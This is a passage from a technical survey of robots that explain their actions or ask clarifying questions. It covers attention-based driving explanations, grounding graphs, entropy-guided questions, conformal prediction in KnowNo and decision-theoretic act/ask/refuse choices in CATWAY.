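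Their controller receives dashboard camera images and the car's recent motion, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and uses a mechanism called attention to give each region a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The controller computes its outputs from the weighted sum of the regions, so a region with almost no weight can hardly affect the car.

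A second network writes the sentences. To train it, the team showed crowd workers 6,984 videos of people driving, about 77 hours in all. The workers imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why. The team built three versions of the writer, all of which received the controller's commands:

- **Strong alignment:** the writer uses the controller's own attention weights, so it draws on the same parts of the image.
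- **Weak alignment:** the writer has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
- **Rationalisation:** the writer has its own weights and no penalty, so it can base its sentence on anything in the image.

The penalty for weak alignment is

λ × Σ α_c × log(α_c / α_w),

where α_c is the weight the controller gives a region, α_w is the weight the writer gives it, and the sum covers all regions and video frames. It is zero when the weights match. The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts in training.

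In one clip, the controller's attention was on a slow car ahead. The aligned models produced the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The model without alignment produced the explanation that the vehicle was turning right, which described the vehicle's action but left out the car the controller had probably responded to.

Human judges saw little difference between the methods overall. Three judges rated explanations for each of 250 clips, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges accepted it. Weak alignment was correct in 66.0% of clips, rationalisation in 64.0% and strong alignment in 62.4%. The gap between the best two was five clips. The aligned versions did better than rationalisation on automatic scores, which measure how closely a sentence resembles what the crowd workers wrote.

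Neither comparison shows that the explanations were faithful. The crowd workers had to infer from the video why a human driver had braked. A generated sentence that resembles theirs is plausible, but the network may have braked for another reason. MIRIAM's explanations of underwater vehicles had the same weakness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can supply a true account of the controller's reasons to train the explanation generator.

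Attention narrows down which parts of the image may have influenced the car's behaviour, but a region can receive weight and still have no effect. In earlier work, one method of testing regions for a real effect removed about 60% of the heavily weighted area. Kim and colleagues left this step for later. A direct test would cover the red light in the image and check whether the controller still brakes.

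The writer also has no influence on the driving, because the team trained the controller first and kept it fixed while training the writer. A wrong sentence could still mislead a passenger.

### What the programme concluded

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective written when the programme ended by people who had managed or evaluated it. It reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, including about 1,900 who had a researcher guiding them through the experiment.

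They conclude that no kind of explanation suits every user, and that measuring whether an explanation works is still difficult. DARPA originally planned to test the teams' systems on common problems, but dropped this plan to explore a wider range of applications. Its evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its studies. The decision may have produced more varied research, but it left no direct comparison between, say, reward bars and written reasons on the same task. The psychology team failed to produce the computer model of explanation that DARPA had requested, although its descriptive models helped the other teams design their experiments.

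DARPA had assumed that the most accurate systems would be the hardest to explain. The retrospective reports evidence that explanations can also improve performance, because training a system to explain itself gives it more to learn from. Turek, the programme's second manager, gives an example from image recognition in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*. A program that checked whether it was looking at the right evidence identified birds correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% without the check.

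Berkeley's car, however, did show the trade-off between explainability and performance that DARPA had assumed. When the team made the controller concentrate on fewer regions of the image, its attention became easier to interpret and the written explanations improved, but its driving commands matched the human drivers slightly less well. The average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared at the setting that produced the best explanations.

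Turek's summary of the user studies fits the results of the Oregon State game. Explanations help only if the task is hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. They help most when the system is wrong, as they did with the scouting robot whose camera missed gunmen. Turek also reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but this is weak evidence of a benefit, because RoboLeader's operators placed more trust in versions that led them to choose worse routes.

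### Passengers and driving models that state reasons

Kim and colleagues hoped that explanations would make people in a car more willing to accept the car, help them anticipate what it will do, and help them tell it what they want. They expected rationalisations to help only with acceptance. Their experiment tested none of these benefits, because the judges rated sentences about video clips and did not have to predict or influence a car. A passenger might also want fewer explanations than the judges read, since most braking needs no explanation.

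Later work at Berkeley let users give a car advice in the form of written rules. Turek reports that this made the car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone, but his slides give no figures. Advice at least lets a person act on what she has learned. If a car explains that it is driving on because the road is clear, but she has seen a child behind a parked van, the explanation alone is of little use to her.

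In newer driving systems, such as Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo, one model produces both the written reasons and the driving decisions. If the model writes the reason before it plans the manoeuvre, the reason can influence the driving, which was impossible in Berkeley's design. But the order alone doesn't prove that it does, because the model may plan the same path from the camera images whatever it has written.

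To test whether the written reason affects the car's driving, researchers keep the images the same and replace the reason, for example changing "a pedestrian is about to cross" to "the road is clear". If the car slows down exactly as before, the reason had no effect. If its path changes, the reason has some influence, although the model may also be responding to factors the written reason leaves out. Researchers test the stated reasoning of language models in similar ways.

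Letting the explanation influence the manoeuvre also creates a new risk. If Berkeley's explanation generator had left out a pedestrian, the passenger would have heard a poor explanation, but the car would still have braked as usual. In a model that uses its own explanation to plan, the same omission could keep the car from braking.

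## A robotic forklift that asks which pallet is meant

A supervisor may understand a robot and still get the wrong result because her own command was unclear. "Put the pallet on the truck" is ambiguous if there are two pallets in the yard. SHRDLU could detect this kind of ambiguity easily because it had a complete record of the blocks in its simulated world. A robot with cameras is always somewhat uncertain about what it is looking at and what a phrase refers to, so almost every command is ambiguous to some degree. If it asked about every uncertainty, answering could take the supervisor as much effort as doing the job herself.

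In 2012 and 2013, Stefanie Tellex, Robin Deits and colleagues worked on getting a robotic forklift developed at MIT to clarify vague commands. The forklift had to find the unclear part of a command, ask about it, and use the answer. The US Army and Navy paid for part of the research.

### The grounding graph

Grounding means linking the words in a command to particular objects, places or actions in the world. Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a Probabilistic Approach to Acquiring Information from Human Partners Using Language*, describe how the forklift does this. It divides the command into phrases and builds a grounding graph, a network with three kinds of variable:

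- **λ (lambda)** is a phrase from the command, such as "the pallet".
- **γ (gamma)** is the object, place, path or event that the phrase refers to. The robot has to work this out.
- **φ (phi)** is true if the phrase and the proposed object or event match, and false if they don't.

For "Pick up the pallet", one γ stands for the pallet and another for the action. The graph connects them, because the robot must pick up the same pallet that the phrase refers to. A statistical model, trained on commands paired with robot actions, estimates how likely each match is. The robot then looks for the objects and actions that give the highest value of

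Π p(φ_i = true | λ_i, Γ_i),

which multiplies the probabilities of a match for all the phrases. Γ_i stands for the objects or actions that phrase i involves. Since the model scores each phrase separately, the robot can interpret a command it has never met before, provided it has learned about similar phrases.

### Finding the unclear phrase

The graph also shows which phrases the robot is unsure about. For each phrase, the robot can turn the scores of the candidate objects into probabilities that add up to 1. It can then calculate their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

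H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 if the robot is certain, 1 bit if two candidates are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. Suppose the command is "Put the pallet on the truck", and the robot sees two pallets and two vehicles:

| Phrase | Candidates | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the pallet" | Tyre pallet 0.5, box pallet 0.5 | −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) | 1 bit |
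| "the truck" | Truck 0.9, trailer 0.1 | −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) | 0.47 bits |

The robot should therefore ask about the pallet. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012) used this kind of estimate to have the robot ask about the phrase it was least sure about.

After calculating the entropy of a phrase, the robot still has to choose how to word its question. With four equally likely pallets, it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. "Is it this one?" removes 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, which leaves three candidates. "Is it one of the two on the left?" removes 1 bit. "Which one?" could remove all 2 bits, but only if the robot understands the reply, which could be almost anything.

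Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, therefore compared possible questions by how much each was expected to reduce the entropy. They reported that the robot understood commands more accurately than in earlier work and needed fewer questions than when it chose them by simpler methods.

### Using the answer

An answer such as "the one that has boxes" means little by itself. The forklift has to connect it to the command, which it does in four steps:

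1. It builds grounding graphs for the command, the question and the answer.
2. A trained classifier predicts which phrases refer to the same thing. Here these are "the pallet", "which one" and "the one".
3. The robot merges the γ variables of these phrases into a single variable.
4. It searches the merged graph for the best match.

The chosen pallet now has to fit both "the pallet" and "that has boxes". Suppose the two pallets started with a probability of 0.5 each, and the model gives the new phrase a 0.95 chance of matching the box pallet and a 0.05 chance of matching the tyre pallet. Multiplying each pallet's two probabilities and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the box pallet a probability of 0.95. The entropy for "the pallet" falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, and "the truck" becomes the least certain phrase.

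Tellex and colleagues demonstrated this on one short dialogue. The person told the robot to pick up the pallet, the robot asked which one, and the person answered that it was the one with boxes. The robot had slightly favoured a pallet of tyres before the answer, but it correctly chose the boxes after merging the graphs.

Their larger test covered only the merging. It used commands in which two phrases refer to the same thing, such as "the second crate on the right" followed by "pick it up". Merging changed the robot's interpretation of 31 phrases and corrected 13 of them. Many of the other changes replaced one wrong object with another, or involved phrases such as "the tire pallet" that fitted more than one object. The robot could have asked about the ambiguous phrases, but a question might not have helped where its model confused left and right. The researchers also supplied the correct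 grammatical analysis of each command, which a working robot would have to produce itself.

### Well-chosen questions against random ones

Hemachandra and Walter, in *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations*, tested how much the choice of question matters. A guide leads a robotic wheelchair through a building and describes the rooms, for example by saying that the lounge is down the hallway. Several rooms may fit that description, so the wheelchair can ask yes-or-no questions about its surroundings ("Is the lounge near me?") or about places elsewhere ("Is the lounge near the conference room?").

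The researchers ran the program on recordings of two tours, with a person answering its questions. They compared it with a version that asked nothing and one that asked the same number of questions at random. The score for each description measured how well the places the robot considered likely overlapped with the real one. Over the six descriptions, the average score was about 30% without questions, 46% with random questions and 81% with questions the program chose.

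Low entropy did not always mean the robot was right. After two questions about a lounge "in front of us", the entropy had fallen by almost four-fifths, but the score was only 43.8%. The robot may have settled on the wrong place or drawn the room's boundaries badly, which also lowers the score. In either case, a supervisor who saw only the low entropy would have trusted the robot's map too much.

Hemachandra and Walter also noticed that the method of Deits and colleagues did not decide when to ask. The forklift asked its questions right after the command. Hemachandra and Walter's wheelchair could wait until it reached a place where the question would be more useful, or not ask at all. It subtracted a penalty from each question's expected gain, based on how recently it had asked anything and how recently it had asked about the same place. The researchers set this penalty by hand and suggested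 that future versions learn it from user studies.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot at Brown University that hands people objects from a table weighs the value of an answer against the time it takes to ask. If it is sure enough which object the person wants, it hands over the object. Otherwise, it holds its gripper over its best guess and asks "this one?" One of its developers explains in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that if the robot already knows the answer, asking just takes up time.

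The robot estimates what the person wants from her words and from the direction in which she points. Like the scouting robot that searched for gunmen, it uses a partially observable Markov decision process to choose its next action. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, gave each action a reward:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
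| Picking the right object | +10 |
| Picking the wrong object | −12.5 |
| Asking "this one?" | −6 |
| Waiting for more speech or gestures | −1 |

Suppose the robot has narrowed the request down to two spoons and believes with probability p that she wants the left one. If it picks that spoon immediately, its expected reward is

10p − 12.5(1 − p) = 22.5p − 12.5.

If the robot asks, its reward drops by 6, but it can then pick the right spoon, since "no" means she wants the other one. Assuming she answers truthfully and the robot hears her correctly, its reward is 10 − 6 = 4.

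| Probability that the guess is right | Reward for picking now | Reward for asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 3.25 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 4 | Pick |
| 0.9 | 7.75 | 4 | Pick |

The two choices are equal at p = 0.73. Above that, the robot should pick the spoon even though some uncertainty remains. If it only minimised entropy, it would keep asking, because a truthful answer would still reduce the entropy.

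The threshold also depends on how serious a mistake would be, which entropy does not measure. If the penalty for picking the wrong object were 100 instead of 12.5, the robot should ask unless it was about 95% sure. A forklift should therefore ask more often before moving a pallet of explosives than before moving a pallet of tyres, even if it is equally uncertain about both.

Whitney and colleagues first based the costs on how many seconds each action took, then adjusted them in simulations and a small pilot study to make the robot fast and accurate. Someone has to choose these costs for every new task. They also don't guarantee a limit on how often the robot will make a mistake without asking, which some later household robots try to provide.

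### Asking sometimes, always or never

Sixteen people tested the robot by asking it for bowls, markers and spoons. There were two identical objects of each kind, so a person could not get the right spoon just by saying "spoon". Each person used three versions of the robot. One never asked questions, another always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% sure, and the third used the rewards to decide whether to ask.

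For half the participants, the objects were close together and the person stood over three metres away, which made pointing hard to interpret. In this setup, the robot that chose when to ask was on average 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked, and was not significantly slower. It was also about a second faster than the robot that always asked.

The other participants stood closer to the objects, which were also further apart. All three versions of the robot were right more than 97% of the time, so extra questions could improve accuracy only slightly. The version that chose when to ask was 3.28 seconds faster than the one that always asked.

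On the crowded table, the robot that always asked was slightly less accurate than the one that chose when to ask, though the difference could be due to chance. Whitney and colleagues had expected constant questions to give the highest accuracy. They suggest that each question gave the speech recogniser another chance to make a mistake, as it repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand".

The questions may also have given people a wrong idea of the robot. Many used phrases like "the spoon to the left of the bowl", and 6 of the 16 participants believed that the robot understood them. In fact, it ignored the spatial relation and relied on the other words, the person's pointing and the answers to its questions. Whitney and colleagues interpret this as a sign that questions make a robot seem more competent. A supervisor with the same mistaken belief might trust such a phrase when the robot doesn't ask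 a question.

### Asking about properties

The Brown robot could ask about only one object at a time, which becomes slow if there are many. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) studied how people choose questions in a more confusing setting. Twenty-two participants played a robot on a virtual spacecraft and received text orders from a commander. They had to put away tools with invented names, such as "temporal emitter", so they could not tell from the name which tool the commander meant.

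Half of what participants wrote were open questions, such as what the tool looked like. Yes-or-no questions made up 15%, and questions that listed options made up 3%. Participants needed an average of 1.72 questions to work out what the commander meant. They asked most often about colour, although only half of the tools varied by colour.

The researchers then built a program that calculates the entropy of each property, such as colour or size, and asks about the one expected to give the most information. Suppose three tools could be the emitter. One is red, one blue and one green, and two are large while one is small. "What colour is it?" gives 1.58 bits and identifies the tool with one question. "What size is it?" and "Is it red?" each give only 0.92 bits. The program also looks for the smallest set of properties that distinguishes all the objects, so it doesn't ask about properties they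 share.

In simulations, Gervits and colleagues compared the program with one that asked at random about properties it did not yet know:

| Setting | Random choice | Choice by entropy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 2.75 questions | 1.75 questions | 1.72 questions |
| Random worlds, objects differing in three properties | 5.09 | 1.80 | Not tested |
| Random worlds, objects differing in seven properties | 2.66 | 1.85 | Not tested |

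The program asked about as many questions as people did, but it had the advantage of a second program that answered every question correctly, so it always found the right object in the end. A human supervisor may not remember the colour, or may use a word the robot doesn't know.

Gervits and colleagues call their method decision-theoretic because the program chooses the question with the highest expected utility. However, its utilities measure only information and include no penalty for interrupting the commander. The program keeps asking until one candidate remains, even if it is almost certain which one is meant. A robot in a large warehouse would need both the spacecraft program's better way of deciding what to ask and a rule for when to stop, which the Brown robot's rewards could provide.

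### Which questions people prefer

Counting bits is also a poor guide to which wording people like. Marge and Rudnicky (2015), in *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, asked 30 people to write what a search-and-rescue robot should say when it received an unclear order. 74% of the responses offered alternatives, and only 14% were yes-or-no questions. Marge and Rudnicky had expected that, with two possible objects, people would choose a yes-or-no question about one of them, which is shorter than a list and identifies the right object even if the answer is "no".

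The 74% included questions about a distinguishing feature, such as which colour the operator meant, as well as literal lists. The instructions had ruled out a bare "which one?", which may have steered people towards offering alternatives. Participants also wrote the robot's questions without having to answer them, and an operator who hears fifty a day might come to prefer shorter ones.

In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz tested how many options a robot should list. They asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug when several were on the table. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to name both ("Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?") rather than ask "Which mug would you like?" With three mugs, only 20% wanted the full list. The study did not include a yes-or-no question,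 so the evidence that people prefer a list to a yes-or-no question comes from Marge and Rudnicky.

In a later test, Williams and Scheutz showed 182 people pictures of bottles, mugs or markers and asked them to choose the best question. When a picture showed two objects, the most popular question named both. When it showed three or four, most people chose a question about colour, and only 20% to 24% chose "Which one do you need?" The entropy method on the spacecraft would often select a colour question too, because colour distinguished all the objects in the pictures.

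For two equally likely objects, though, a yes-or-no question about one and a question listing both each remove exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. A rule that only minimises uncertainty therefore rates them equally, and adding a penalty for every word favours the yes-or-no question, which most people avoided. A designer could instead give each wording its own penalty based on how users respond to it, or use entropy to decide what to ask about and a separate rule to phrase the question.

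The wording can also show the supervisor what the robot has already understood. In the first study by Williams and Scheutz, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The preferred version shows that the robot knows it should bring a mug and is unsure only about which one. Williams and Scheutz criticise earlier systems for asking questions like "What do the words X refer to?", which leave the person wondering whether the robot has understood anything else.

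### Unknown objects and vague goals

Most of these robots choose among things they already have on record. The Brown robot had a list of every object on the table, with each object's location and the words people might use for it. The wheelchair's method assumed that the room the guide meant was already on its map. If the supervisor means a pallet that the forklift has not detected, a method like this divides the probability among the pallets it has detected. The forklift may then assign a high probability to the wrong pallet, or ask her to choose between two pallets she doesn't want.

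The software of Williams and Scheutz handles one such case without asking. If someone sends the robot to a room at the end of the hall and it has no record of such a room, it assumes that one exists and goes to look for it. This avoids a needless question, but only works if the person is right about the room.

All the systems dealt mainly with reference, or which object or place a phrase means. A grounding graph can also represent actions and paths, so it could help with some other ambiguities. But "get the yard ready for tomorrow's delivery" doesn't specify how the supervisor wants the yard to look, and the robot can't work that out from a list of pallets. It would have to generate possible goals before it could calculate which one was most uncertain.

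When people on the virtual spacecraft had to find out for themselves which tools to move, 17.8% of their questions were about the goal of the task, compared with 8.5% when the commander told them what to do. Gervits and colleagues built their program for the situation with explicit instructions and gave it only questions about the properties and locations of objects.

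## Household robots that ask when a language-model planner is unsure

The MIT forklift could choose between two pallets it had detected, but it could not interpret a command like "get the yard ready". A large language model can suggest meanings for such a command because it has learned from text how people usually do these things. Researchers therefore began to use language models as planners for household robots. The model receives a command and a written description of the scene, then writes the next step, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". Other software turns that step into movements.

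A language-model planner can be wrong without giving any sign of uncertainty. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl next to the plastic one, the model may choose the metal bowl. It assigns probabilities to its answers, but these can be far too high or too low. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind that uses these probabilities to decide when to ask a person. KnowNo offers a statistical guarantee even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

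### From confidence scores to a question

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds "an option not listed here" as E. The model then picks a letter, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Comparing letters works better than comparing whole sentences, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities regardless of their meaning.

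The software then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases to decide which options to keep:

1. The developers collect calibration cases, which are scenes and commands like those the robot will meet, and mark the right option in each.
2. They score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence.
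3. They sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here 1 − ε is the success rate they want. This score is the adjusted quantile, q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the target is 90%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the developers take the 18th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Someone now asks the robot for "the mug", and the model considers four options:

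| Option | Confidence | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the red mug | 0.55 | Yes |
| Bring the blue mug | 0.35 | Yes |
| Bring the glass | 0.07 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which mug the person wants. If the model had given the red mug 0.80 and the blue one 0.15, the robot would have brought the red mug without asking.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, and whenever that happens, the robot keeps the right option.

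This reasoning does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. A poor model often gives the right option little confidence during calibration, which lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. The robot still reached its target, but it needed help with 86% of commands instead of 67%.

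### What the guarantee covers

For a one-step plan, the options the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the right one in at least 1 − ε of new cases. If the person then chooses correctly, the robot takes the right step at least that often. This rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky set of 19 cases could do much worse. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set with which the robot would reach the target rate. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

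A guarantee for each step would not be enough for a longer plan. If a robot had a 90% chance of getting each of five steps right, independently of the others, it would complete only 59% of its tasks without an error. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its least confident step. If the model gave the right steps confidences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, the task's score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The resulting threshold applies at every step and guarantees that the robot keeps the right option throughout at least 1 − ε of tasks. However, this method lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

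The guarantee covers the robot's success rate over all commands, not its success rate when it acts without asking. Suppose it receives 100 commands, asks about 80 and gets all of those right, but gets 10 of the other 20 wrong. It has met a target of 90%, although it was wrong half the time when it didn't ask.

The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the written description of the scene is accurate, and that the robot can physically carry out the step it chose. Most importantly, it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the developers calibrate the robot in a kitchen and its owner uses it in a workshop, its scores may nearly always be higher than they were in the kitchen, and the argument about rankings no longer holds. The argument can also fail when the commands are familiar but the mix is different. If most calibration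 commands were clear and most of the owner's are vague, the success rate may fall below the target. The threshold does not adjust to such changes, so someone has to collect new calibration cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect these in its owner's home, with the owner stating what each command meant.

### Tests in simulation and with real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation, where a robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls in response to vague commands. Some commands used an unusual word for an object, some gave a vague number such as "a few blocks", and some left out which side of a bowl a block should go on. The researchers set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials for each kind of command. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target than the other methods they tried.

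They then tested it on real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to the preferences of an imagined person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. The planner was given only some of these preferences. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot picked up objects and put them in drawers or threw them away. The comparison method added up the confidence scores of the options, starting with the highest, until the total passed a threshold, and asked for help if this took more than one option. The researchers chose the threshold so that both methods planned equally well in simulation and would differ mainly in how often they asked.

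| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Adding up confidences | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Adding up confidences | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | Never |

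Asking questions clearly helped, but the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The guarantee does not cover failures such as dropping an object, so in the kitchen the robot met the 85% target for planning but completed only 76% of its tasks.

### Introspective planning

Much of the work since these 2023 results has tried to reduce needless questions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the language model reason about a command before it states its confidence. They first give it 400 example commands with the right options, and it explains why those options are right. For each new command, the software finds the three most similar examples and gives their explanations to the model. An example about a metal tray in an oven might help the model infer that only one of two bowls belongs in a microwave.

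The model can then choose the valid options directly, or the software can apply conformal prediction to the model's confidence scores. Liang and colleagues compared both versions with KnowNo on written household commands, some of which involved safety risks. All three used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The two conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Method | Right option kept | Asked | Asked about a clear command | Wrong when it did not ask |
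|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The second-to-last column gives the share of clear commands that led to a question, and the last gives the share of actions taken without asking that were wrong, so the two percentages have different totals. KnowNo almost exactly met its target, yet more than a third of the actions it took without asking were wrong. Introspective planning reduced both kinds of error, but it did best without conformal prediction, which provides the guarantee. A designer may therefore have to choose between better average performance and a guaranteed minimum.

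Liang and colleagues also tried 100 commands with objects and instructions that had not appeared in the calibration cases. KnowNo kept the right option in 80% of them with GPT-3.5 and in 85% with GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 result is five points below the target, but chance could explain a gap of that size in 100 cases. The guarantee does not hold for such unfamiliar commands, although the robot may still handle them well.

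### Which commands deserve a question

To test when robots ask, researchers have to define which commands are ambiguous, and people may disagree about this. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands with the help of language models and checked them by hand. Each pair contains a clear command and an ambiguous version of it. In one pair, the clear command is to make coffee and pour it into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version leaves out "ceramic", although there is also a glass mug.

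Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous commands by what the robot needs to settle them. For 42%, it needs to know the person's preference and should ask. For another 42.5%, common sense is enough, as when a robot has to choose an appliance for toasting bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. The researchers expect the robot to settle most commands in the last two groups by itself, though they are more tolerant of obvious questions about safety.

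Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, the newest released in 2024, and all three methods did poorly with every model. The robot usually asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing. A simpler method, in which the model labelled its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", identified the intended action more often in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that KnowNo's earlier results were better because its test commands were short and involved only three or four objects.

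Some of the disagreement between robot and benchmark may come from flaws in the benchmark. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reused part of AmbiK but left out pairs in which the robot had to choose between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just take one. The choice between the two mugs looks like such a case. By AmbiK's standard, a robot that picks a mug without asking has made a mistake, but many owners would rather not be asked.

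Other commands depend on facts that only the user knows. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a planner for large homes and tests it on ten ambiguous commands, once with a fixed automatic reply to its questions and once with a user's replies. One command was to bring the vase "Anna gifted me" to "my bedroom". The planner asked whether the vase in the living room was the right one and which of four bedrooms belonged to the user. It succeeded with the user's answers and failed with the automatic reply. Its questions can contain labels such as "juice_357", which a resident would not know unless the robot also pointed to the carton or described it.

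Commands to tidy up leave even more open, because the person may have a particular arrangement in mind. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) present a system that asks about such preferences and turns the answers into detailed instructions. They report that it produced more accurate and consistent arrangements than another recent system, and note that models without this guidance often treat a vague command as clear. This CLARA is unrelated to the earlier system of the same name, which sorted commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones.

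### Asking, acting or refusing

KnowNo decides only between acting and asking, but some commands are impossible or dangerous, and a robot should refuse those. Derner's program, CATWAY, estimates how likely a command is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost, much as the Brown University robot weighed a wrong object against the time a question takes. Derner set these costs:

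| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program assigns a command a 90% probability of being clear, 4% of being ambiguous, 2% of being infeasible and 4% of being unsafe. Carrying it out has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 + 0.02 × 3 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.06. Asking has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.00, and refusing has one of 3.72. The robot should therefore ask, even though the command is very probably clear. If the probabilities were 92% for clear and 2% for unsafe, the expected loss of carrying out the command would fall to 0.66, and the robot should go ahead.

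The probabilities KnowNo relied on are harder to get than they were in 2023, because many commercial models no longer provide them. An alternative is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. Derner tried this with small versions of current models from three families (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step. All ten answers matched in 74% to 98% of the calibration cases, depending on the model, so the counts often showed little about how uncertain the model was. CATWAY therefore also has the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the command is, and combines these ratings with the counts.

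On 441 household commands, CATWAY's average penalty per command was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a conformal rule similar to KnowNo's and 0.83 for simply telling the model to choose between acting, asking and refusing. CATWAY carried out none of the unsafe commands, but the simple instruction led to only one such error in 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage over it came from reducing other mistakes. CATWAY also carried out fewer of the clear household commands, 72% compared with 92% for the simple instruction.

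Derner then used the same settings for a factory robot and an office delivery robot. Conformal prediction offers no guarantee after such a change, but the conformal rule did almost as well as CATWAY there (0.053 against 0.052). These tests used written commands and no physical robot. Derner also chose which designs to compare, and the rule for selecting among them, after seeing test results, which may have made CATWAY look somewhat better than it would on new data.

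### Robots trained to ask

In all these systems, a language model chooses a step and separate software moves the robot. A vision-language-action model instead learns to turn camera images and a command directly into movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, names ambiguous and underspecified commands as one of two main difficulties these models have in understanding instructions. Most of these models cannot ask for clarification, so a robot told to hand over "the mug" when there are several may reach for one without checking which was meant.

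Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, trained a robot arm to ask questions about ambiguous commands and to carry them out. They first trained its planner, a small model that processes images and text, on 1,150 artificial conversations about such commands. A larger model wrote the conversations from pictures of the robot's workspace, and people checked them. The researchers then trained a second network to move the arm, using 410 demonstrations in which a person controlled it remotely.

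The researchers kept the planner fixed during this second stage. When they let even part of it change, it lost its ability to hold a conversation as it learned to move. Something similar could happen to other robots whose makers train one model both to converse and to move.

The planner signals whether each command the robot receives is ambiguous. If it is, the arm stays still while the robot asks the user to clarify. Once the user answers, the planner rewrites the command in full, for example replacing "the fruit" with "the peach". It then checks that the object is there before the arm moves. If the object is missing or the task is unsafe, the robot refuses.

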